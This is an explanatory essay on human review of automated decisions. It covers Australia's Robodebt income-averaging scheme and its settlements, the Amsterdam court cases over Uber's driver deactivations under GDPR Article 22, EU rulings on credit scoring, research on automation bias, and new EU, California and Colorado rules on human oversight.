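Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion between July 2015 and November 2019 from about 433,000 people, whom it accused of receiving too much in benefits. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. Unlike the job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who chose between imaginary systems, these people faced real demands for money, often for months.

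Robodebt used a computer to compare tax records with benefit records and apply fixed rules to the differences, without machine learning. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, whose staff had previously done much of this work. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But the department had also changed how it calculated debts and who had to provide the evidence, so removing caseworkers may not explain all of the harm.

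### Thirteen fortnights without work

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office is interested in the whole year, and its records normally give only a total. Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report he wrote as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman after investigating complaints, explains how the department turned one into the other:

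1. The system compared the income a person had declared to Centrelink with the income that employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If the difference was large enough, the system sent the person a letter or an online message. The person had 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figures.
3. If the person did not respond, or accepted the figures without entering their pay for each fortnight, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported.
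4. The system recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded any excess back, in many cases with a 10% recovery fee.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 in a year, working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The worker has no work in the other 13 fortnights, so claims benefit and correctly declares an income of zero. The employer reports only that the job lasted all year. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats the worker as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work.

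Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight for someone with no income and A$100 for someone who earns A$1,000. Although the worker owes nothing, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, which makes a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the recovery fee.

Averaging is accurate if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and Glenn found that it sometimes worked in people's favour. But people who move in and out of casual work are especially likely to have uneven earnings and to need benefits between jobs. The department told Glenn that it had not estimated how often averaging would make debts too high or too low.

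Even a correct annual total could produce a false debt. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S accepted the tax office's figure online because it was right, not realising that the system would average it. He then received a demand for A$3,777, which the department later reduced to zero.

People who disputed a debt had to show what they had earned each fortnight, sometimes six years earlier. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and the department's own website had told people to keep employment records for six months.

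### What compliance officers used to do

The department had compared benefit records with employers' reports since 2004. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and gave the roughly 20,000 highest-risk cases to compliance officers. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the pay for each fortnight. Departmental guidelines allowed averaging only after an officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual figures, and warned that it could give the wrong result for people whose income varied.

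The department changed this procedure before automating it. In July 2015 it began an interim process in which staff assessed 100,000 cases without asking employers for records. If someone did not respond, or responded incompletely, an officer averaged the person's income by hand, using the calculation that later made Robodebt notorious. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's versions.

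People who did respond to the interim process at least spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation, tell them what evidence they needed and enter it for them. Glenn thought the project's managers had not appreciated how important this was when they moved the process online.

The online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and expanded in September. The department expected to examine around 783,000 discrepancies in the financial year 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as under the old procedure. Compliance officers working at the old rate of 20,000 a year would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Because manual work was slow, it had limited how many people a bad method could harm, even if the officers never noticed its flaws. The officers had also concentrated on the most suspicious cases, so those left for the computer may well have been more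 likely to have an innocent explanation.

### Trying to reach a person

Until 20 January 2017 the department's initial letters left out the telephone number of its compliance helpline. People rang Centrelink's general numbers instead, where they waited a long time for staff who often did not understand the system. The department had told these staff to first send callers back online, although they could refer those who were struggling to the helpline. Many people's files contained a note with the same instruction.

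One man, Mr R, rang to say he did not know how to use the website and asked whether he could get help at a Centrelink office. He said he was told that he could not have an appointment and that staff would direct him to a computer. A week later he gave his details over the phone to somebody who entered them for him, and he turned out to owe nothing.

Another complainant, Ms D, suspected that the system had averaged her income and asked online for a reassessment. She told Glenn that at 2 am the next day she received a text message saying that a review had confirmed the debt. She had not yet handed in her payslips. When a specialist later used them to recalculate the debt, it fell by 85%.

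Glenn reports similar reductions for several others.

| Person | First debt | After reassessment | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B | A$1,442 | A$268 | The letters went to her parents' address, where she no longer lived |
| Ms C | A$4,386 | A$508 | She did not know how to correct the fortnightly figures |
| Ms D | A$2,203 | A$332 | She could not see where to enter her fortnightly pay |
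| Ms G | A$2,914 | A$610 | The letters went to an online account that she had set up only for Medicare |
| Ms H | A$5,875 | Nothing | The tax data showed her working all year, but she had left in November |
| Mr S | A$3,777 | Nothing | He confirmed the annual total, and the system averaged it |

These six debts fell from a total of about A$20,600 to A$1,700. Glenn chose the cases to illustrate complaints, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the system was wrong. Many of the problems in them were quite ordinary, and someone with the right information could fix them.

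But speaking to a person did not always help. Ms H sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year. She told Glenn that another officer said there was "nothing" she could do without payslips and a certificate from her former employer. Yet Centrelink's records showed that it had contacted the employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left. Ms M had at least eight contacts with Centrelink over three months and was still waiting for a review.

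### "How do you fight that?"

The Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", a finding quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that some people took out loans or sold their cars to pay, and others described feeling ashamed.

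An earlier Senate inquiry also heard from people who had received debts. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) reproduces a committee report that quotes one of them. The person described being told by phone that their circumstances had changed when they had not, asked "How do you fight that?" and said they had lost their trust in the government.

This person was able to talk to an official, but the official repeated the mistaken claim. The person objected both that the government had got the facts wrong and that an official would not take their word about their own life. The complaint, which concerns respect as well as accuracy, fits both the instrumental and the relational accounts of voice.

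Feeling like a criminal differs somewhat from feeling like a number, because Haslam's mechanistic dehumanisation involves indifference, whereas an accusation of taking public money implies dishonesty. The computer was not the only source of that stigma. Justice Beach quotes the Royal Commission's finding that, shortly before the government adopted the scheme, the minister responsible for social services had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Caseworkers who shared this attitude might have made people feel just as ashamed.

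The distress could be severe. Ms C told the minister that she had missed shifts because of the hours she spent on the phone to Centrelink, had lost her job and was having suicidal thoughts. The department does not seem to have recorded her email as a complaint. Thirteen days after she sent it, a manual reassessment reduced her debt by almost 90%.

TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* says the Royal Commission found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides. Beach more cautiously refers to many documented deaths "connected to" the assertion of a debt. He was approving a settlement, so he did not have to decide what had caused any particular death. There is also no good reason to attribute these deaths to one feature of the scheme, such as the lack of a phone number, because people faced the debt, the accusation and the difficulty of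 contesting it all at once.

### Repayment and compensation

The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, sometimes by reducing their later benefits or taking their tax refunds. It paid a further A$112 million under a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this sum covered interest and legal costs, and the government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts against some group members.

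The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents, which allowed lawyers to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The parties negotiated a new settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

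Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for those from whom the government wrongly took money, and they don't need to provide evidence. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. An individual assessment may include an interview and can lead to a much larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but claimants must document their losses. The court expected the administrator to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

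The fixed payments do not take individual circumstances into account, but they may suit someone who has lost their records or does not want to retell their story. A simple rule is much easier to accept when the government pays by default than when it demands money unless the person can prove it wrong.

Parts of the settlement were still unresolved after June. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the litigation funder was appealing over the A$35 million payment the judge had set for it. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes planned legislation to exempt the compensation from tax and from income tests, so that it would not reduce recipients' benefits.

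### What a caseworker could have fixed

Robodebt used an unlawful calculation, made people disprove their debts, and left them without anyone to help. One way to separate the effects of these problems is to imagine that the department had given everyone a friendly caseworker who had to follow the formula exactly. The caseworker could not contact employers, but could enter a person's actual pay if the person proved it. Otherwise, the caseworker had to average the annual total. The warehouse worker with the false A$5,200 debt might then have been in any of three situations.

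| The worker's situation | What the caseworker does | The debt |
|---|---|---|
| Has payslips but cannot use the website | Enters the pay for each fortnight | Disappears |
| Has no payslips, and the employer has closed | Listens, then averages the income | Remains |
| Never receives the letter | Averages the income without speaking to the worker | Remains |

Even a caseworker with so little power would have helped many people. Mr J, for example, called Centrelink three times, once for more than 47 minutes, and visited an office over a debt of A$92. The department cancelled the debt after he told somebody his earnings. He needed only a person who knew what to type into the system, not sympathy or an exception to the rules.

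The old compliance officers had been useful to people without records because they could get the information from employers. This help is different from negotiation, because someone with a false debt is asking the government to apply the law correctly, and an officer can do that without any freedom to be lenient. (The settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered, so some people did owe money.) Restoring the officers' power to collect evidence would have eased the burden of proof far more than giving people a sympathetic listener.

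The imaginary caseworker could not have corrected the calculation itself either. In the department's 2015 pilot, staff dealt with people by phone, and half of those who got in touch decided to use the tax office's data. Some probably had steady earnings, but others may have made the same mistake as Mr S. A conversation is a weak safeguard if neither person realises that a correct annual total can produce a false debt.

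The changes made after February 2017 give some idea of what better service could achieve. The department put the helpline number in its letters, sent them by registered post and began to accept bank statements in the online system. Officers also intervened when people disputed an assessment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found significant progress on the 2017 recommendations, which were meant to make the system more usable, transparent and fair. These changes must have spared some people a false debt. But until November 2019, the government still relied on averaging for people who did not respond or could not prove what they had earned.

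Glenn had concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department. He recommended that the department warn people about averaging but did not tell it to stop the practice. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. Clearer letters and more patient staff may therefore have persuaded some people to pay money the government had no right to demand.

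Many people could see that something was wrong, but only someone with authority over the whole scheme could stop the calculation. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2017 Taylor, a departmental official, warned her superior of "a very dramatic change" in how the department calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people recognised the scheme's flaws without challenging its results, and suggests that discomfort with uncertainty may have made them too willing to trust the system.

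Human reviewers who could overturn the department's decisions also failed to end the scheme. Members of the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it. An appeal could help the person who brought it, but others continued to receive the same kind of debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) addresses several of these problems separately. It recommends more face-to-face support for vulnerable people, a clear path to review, and publication of the rules that automated systems apply, so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that agencies generally not recover a debt while the person disputes it. Other recommendations include publishing significant tribunal decisions on social security and alerting senior officials to important cases. These last two measures would make it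 harder to treat each successful appeal as an isolated mistake. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that newer automated systems in Australian public services restrict human reviewers in another way. It says a reviewer in the department or at a tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the system then makes the decision again. Under this limit, if the warehouse worker's reviewer had no new payslips to add, the system would have divided A$26,000 by 26 again.

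## Uber's dismissed drivers: when human review is a formality

Human review is of little use to the person who asked for it if the reviewer can only send the case back to the computer. When four drivers dismissed for alleged fraud took Uber to court in Amsterdam, the ride-hailing company said that two members of staff had examined each case and made the final decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found enough evidence of real human involvement in only one of the four cases.

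### Two employees in Kraków

Uber told each driver in a message that it had deactivated their account for fraud. The decision was final, and three of the four messages did not describe the alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the process Uber said it had followed. Software called ERAF first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then considered the case, and internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, both had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

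In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement. In a related case, the same court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which had deducted money from a driver's earnings without any human taking part. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that the Ola ruling was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision.

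The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers, welcomed much of the outcome. But it objected, in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, that workers had to show a decision was automated before they could demand to know how it was made. A driver whose only evidence was a short message about fraud had little chance of showing that.

The Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's reviewers, concluding that their part in the decisions was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how they influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the reviewers worked in an office in Kraków, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.

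The court found only that Uber had provided too little evidence of a real human contribution. It did not find that the employees never opened the files, or that the drivers were innocent. If conscientious reviewers leave no record of their reasoning and never speak to the driver, an outsider cannot distinguish them from reviewers who approve everything. Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

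How much a second reviewer protects drivers depends on whether the two reviewers think independently. Suppose each would clear 30% of the innocent drivers whom the software flags, and one objection is enough to save an account. If the two judge independently, 49% of the innocent drivers (70% of 70%) lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 70% lose them, the same as with a single reviewer.

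### What "solely" means

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Deactivation did both, because it ended a driver's contract with Uber and the income from it.

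A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human was involved. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments (Metikoš, 2023), explains that under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the person has both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, a company could escape the rule by paying somebody to press a button.

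Organisations may still make solely automated decisions when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer the person at least three rights, which match common complaints about automated decisions quite closely. The table uses the example of a driver accused of taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, one of the behaviours that Uber's systems treated as suspicious.

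| Right | Complaint | What it gives the driver |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain human intervention | "There was nobody to talk to." | Someone who can restore the account looks at the case |
| To express a point of view | "Nobody heard my side." | A chance to explain that the usual road was closed |
| To contest the decision | "They got it wrong." | A reconsideration of whether the detour was fraud |

Article 22 does not include a right to negotiate. A driver who inflated a fare while their child was in hospital could tell Uber so, but Uber would not have to be lenient. The article doesn't mention respect either. An employee who read the driver's explanation properly and then rejected it in one cold sentence would probably have complied with Article 22.

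The three rights also do not include a right to an explanation, although a driver can hardly answer an accusation without knowing what it is. Metikoš notes that several academics and the data protection authorities derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest. The drivers instead relied on Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and, in general terms, how much weight it had given each, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why it had dismissed them.

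Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The court thought the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, and that withholding everything was disproportionate.

### The driver who had an interview

The fourth driver had more contact with Uber. The message about this driver's account described the alleged behaviour. Uber also said it had held a personal interview before the deactivation, and no one disputed this. The court accepted the interview as plausible evidence of human intervention, so Article 22 did not apply.

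The fourth driver was able to speak to a person before the decision, which people in many experiments ask for. But the court read the right to information about a decision's logic as covering only solely automated decisions, so this driver's request for that information failed. The three drivers to whom nobody had spoken were therefore entitled to learn more about how the software had judged them than the driver who had been interviewed.

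Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated.

The interview is also better evidence that a human took part than that the human's judgement affected the decision, because an interviewer can decide to follow the software before hearing the driver. The court's approach still makes sense, because a reviewer who talks to the driver can at least learn something missing from the software's data, such as that the road was closed.

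### Penalties, a fine and a new claim

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the information it owed them under their right to an explanation, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had instead sent more details of the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. The judge found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. She wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

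In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger sanction, fining Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The reviewers in the Court of Appeal case had done too little, but in this case the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

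Uber is appealing the fine, which concerns events between 2018 and 2022. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, a figure that excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

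A company that suspects a driver of cheating passengers may have good reason to suspend them temporarily before an employee can read the file. But a driver who depends on each day's fares cannot wait long for a review, and a suspension that Uber considers brief may cost them a week's rent.

Another group, WIE International, has begun a collective claim in the Netherlands about how Uber sets drivers' pay and offers them rides. The Court of Appeal had already treated Uber's pricing as a series of automated decisions that, taken together, significantly affected drivers' income. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from WIE International's summons, cites preliminary estimates by the group's economic consultants that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No judge has yet tested these figures.

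Human review would do little for these drivers. Nobody can check every fare before the app offers it, and a driver who successfully contested one fare would have the next set by the same formula. As with Robodebt's averaging, the formula would have to change for everyone.

### When a bank relies on somebody else's score

The algorithm and the person who uses its result sometimes belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores it calculates to predict whether people will meet their payments. One lender refused a loan to a borrower, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. OQ could therefore have asked both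 organisations without getting an explanation from either.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

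Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores and a loan officer refuses 990 of them. The score has practically determined the outcome, even if the officer signs the refusals. If the officer studies each applicant's finances and refuses 600, the officer's judgement clearly matters more. The court set no threshold between these situations, so lenders still have to guess how heavily they can rely on scores.

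OQ might need help from both the credit agency and the bank. If the agency's record confuses two people with the same name, an employee there can correct it, but the bank decides whether to grant a loan. A bank employee can make an exception for a family emergency but cannot repair the score.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice added, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people must be given an explanation they can understand of how the system actually used their data. A complicated formula is not enough. A company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. This is similar to the sensitivity explanations that participants in the Oxford study rated relatively well. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

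### The rules in December 2026

For people who find work through apps, the EU's Platform Work Directive goes well beyond Article 22. The EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers self-employed drivers as well as employees, and contains several rules on human involvement:

- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
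- Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not punish them for doing so.
- Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. If the platform closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect.
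- Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Under these rules, Uber's fourth driver would still have had the right to an explanation despite being interviewed, because decisions that an algorithm only supports also count. The protection for staff matters because a reviewer who keeps clearing drivers flagged by the software may worry about seeming careless or slow, while one who agrees with it is unlikely to face complaints. But the directive cannot guarantee that reviewers will think hard enough to use their power to disagree.

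The directive does not protect drivers in the United Kingdom, where most of the claimants in the Amsterdam cases worked. The UK has also relaxed its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can fully automate most decisions if they inform people and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

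In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which organisations may make them. The new text would state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a refused borrower can argue that a bank with plenty of loan officers has no need to automate. That argument would fail under the new wording, although the borrower could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The existing text binds companies until the European Parliament and the member states both agree to the change.

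### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Laws that require human review are useful only if reviewers correct errors more often than they introduce them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this in an online experiment with 292 people. Participants made predictions and chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from an equally accurate participant. Some had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation.

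When participants had to hand over the prediction completely, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust its recommendations raised this by seven percentage points, but their involvement made the final predictions worse. They followed the algorithm more closely than they followed the other participant, and they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

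A fall in accuracy is not always a reason to give up on review, however. Suppose fraud software flags 100 drivers, of whom 90 are guilty and ten are innocent. A reviewer clears three of the innocent drivers, but also six of the guilty ones. Mistakes rise from ten to 13, yet three fewer people wrongly lose their livelihoods. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to dismiss an honest driver compared with keeping a dishonest one. Sele and Chugunova's participants were making predictions in which neither kind of mistake was worse than the other.

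Evidence is mixed on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert giving the same advice. This is only partly reassuring, because people who trust all confident advice will still approve an algorithm's mistakes.

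Reviewers may also adopt the biases of an automated system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured a particular race. Participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates when they saw no biased recommendations, but picked the favoured candidates as much as 90% of the time when they did. They could read the applications and had full authority to disagree with the AI, so an employer could have described their work as meaningful human involvement.

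Human reviewers are more useful when they know something the machine doesn't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do better together when the human was the stronger partner, and worse when the AI was. An Uber employee who phones a driver and hears about a closed road may well judge that detour better than the software, but an employee in another country who sees only the software's own data has no such advantage.

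In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as recognising which of an algorithm's predictions are wrong. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who bought the algorithm to the front-line staff who failed to overrule it.

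Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This demanding standard might delay some useful systems. But the department behind Robodebt would have struggled to meet it, because it had not even estimated how often averaging made debts too high.

### A right to a human decision?

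If reviewers often make decisions worse, perhaps people should have a right to a good machine instead, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers several justifications for a right to a human decision and finds none generally convincing. Machines can be more accurate than people across a whole population. Human officials often decide without hearing anyone or giving reasons, and an organisation can build hearings and reasons into an automated process. Officials also judge individuals by generalising from earlier cases, much as algorithms do. Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would also address concerns about discrimination, privacy and due process.

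A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose it gives 100 drivers a 95% probability of fraud, and 95 of them have committed it. The system is already perfectly calibrated, so better calibration cannot help the five honest drivers who lose their work if Uber dismisses everybody in the group. They need somebody or something to consider evidence about their own cases that the system did not have.

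Huq can accept this and give the five drivers an automated appeal. Defenders of a right to human review reply that this would not be enough. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) separates the practical reasons for regulating algorithms from a dignitary one, the concern that algorithms treat people as objects. This is close to what Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanisation. On this view, another person should answer for taking away someone's livelihood, even if a machine would have reached the same result.

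In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knows what a conviction would mean. A machine cannot be dismissed from its job or sent to prison, so its judgement lacks this reciprocity, however accurate it becomes.

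The dignity argument is strongest for criminal trials. It is weaker for Uber's reviews, because an Uber employee in Kraków can lose a job too, but may never have driven for a living and has little reason to imagine changing places with a driver in London. The argument also cannot justify the review Uber provided, since a person who merely approves what the software flags takes no responsibility for judging anyone. By this argument, reviewers must therefore do more than many laws require.

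Wang and colleagues conclude that better performance did not stop job seekers from valuing a right they could invoke, which gives the reply some support. Huq could answer that even a steady preference does not establish a right. People may also want things that leave them worse off, such as a friendly reviewer who makes more mistakes than the machine.

### Comfort without correction

A review that doesn't change the decision may still seem worth having, because a driver who has talked to a considerate employee may leave less humiliated, even without getting the account back. If the decision was correct and the employee would have changed it had the driver given a good reason, the driver has lost nothing and received an honest hearing. Regulators should not object to a review merely because it seldom changes the result.

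If the employee reviewing a dismissal could not or would not have changed the decision, the driver may stop looking for help, believing that somebody has checked the facts. Under Article 22, the driver can also lose the right to learn how the software works if the human involvement looks convincing. If a cursory review is enough to make a decision seem fair, as in the 2026 court experiments, companies have little incentive to pay for a thorough one.

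An honest apology, or a conversation with someone who admits that the decision is final, could provide some of the same comfort without these risks. An employee could tell the driver what the software found, say that no appeal within Uber remains, and explain how to contact a union or a regulator. The law should not count this as human review.

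## New laws in California and Colorado: different rights to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require large companies to let customers speak to a human. A customer who asks for one should normally reach one within 15 minutes. That human does not need the power to change a decision, so the conversation does not count as human review. Three other sets of rules in California and Colorado cover decisions instead of customer service, and give the person involved more power. As of December 2026, none of the four yet applied to anyone, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

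| | California privacy rules | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Covers | Important decisions made without real human involvement | Discipline and dismissal based mainly on software | Important decisions that software materially influences | Customer service at companies with revenue above $500 million |
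| When the person enters | Before the decision (opt-out) or after it (appeal) | Before the employer acts on the software's output | After an adverse decision, on request | When a customer asks, during business hours |
| The person's power | On appeal, can overturn the decision | Can stop the employer from using the output | Can approve, change or override the decision | None required |
| Can the decision subject speak to them? | Can send information to an appeal reviewer | Not before the decision, but gets a contact for questions afterwards | Can send evidence, with no right to a conversation | Yes |
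| Main enforcers | Privacy agency and Attorney General | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney General | Public prosecutors |

### When California counts a human as involved

California approved the privacy rules in September 2025, according to its Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but gave businesses until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, work or pay, according to *Reminder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister. The rules do not apply to government agencies, so they would not have covered a scheme like Robodebt.

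The rules apply only when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker. Under the definition in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a human reviewer counts as involved only if they do three things:

- They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information.
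- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a manager meets all three conditions, the rules no longer cover the decision, and the person affected has no right under them to opt out, appeal or get an explanation. The conditions require much more than a signature, and Uber might have struggled to show that its reviewers in Kraków met them. But a manager who never speaks to the applicant can still meet them, as can one who studies every file and always agrees with the software.

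If nobody passes the test, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the system, explain it on request and let them opt out. According to the National Law Review, the business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. People who appeal can send that reviewer information. Many applicants may not mind that the business chooses which option to offer, since the job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out. However, an applicant with a speech impairment who expects software to misjudge a recorded interview would probably rather avoid the software than be rejected and appeal.

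Another article in the National Law Review mentions a further exception for hiring and admissions. Employers and colleges need not offer an opt-out if they use the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job or the course, and if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

### Colorado's review on request

Colorado's legislature passed SB 26-189 in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, to replace a 2024 AI law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's education, employment, housing, loan, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. It can therefore cover a recruiter's final decision even if the recruiter's involvement would take that decision outside California's privacy rules.

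Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask the organisation to correct wrong personal data. This right does not cover scores, predictions or opinions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). A refused borrower could ask the lender to correct a wrongly recorded late payment, but not to change a credit score.

The person can also ask for "meaningful human review". Duane Morris (2026), a law firm, sets out the statutory definition. The reviewer must have relevant training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant evidence and must not default to the system's output. They must also know enough about the system's purpose, limitations and main factors to understand that output.

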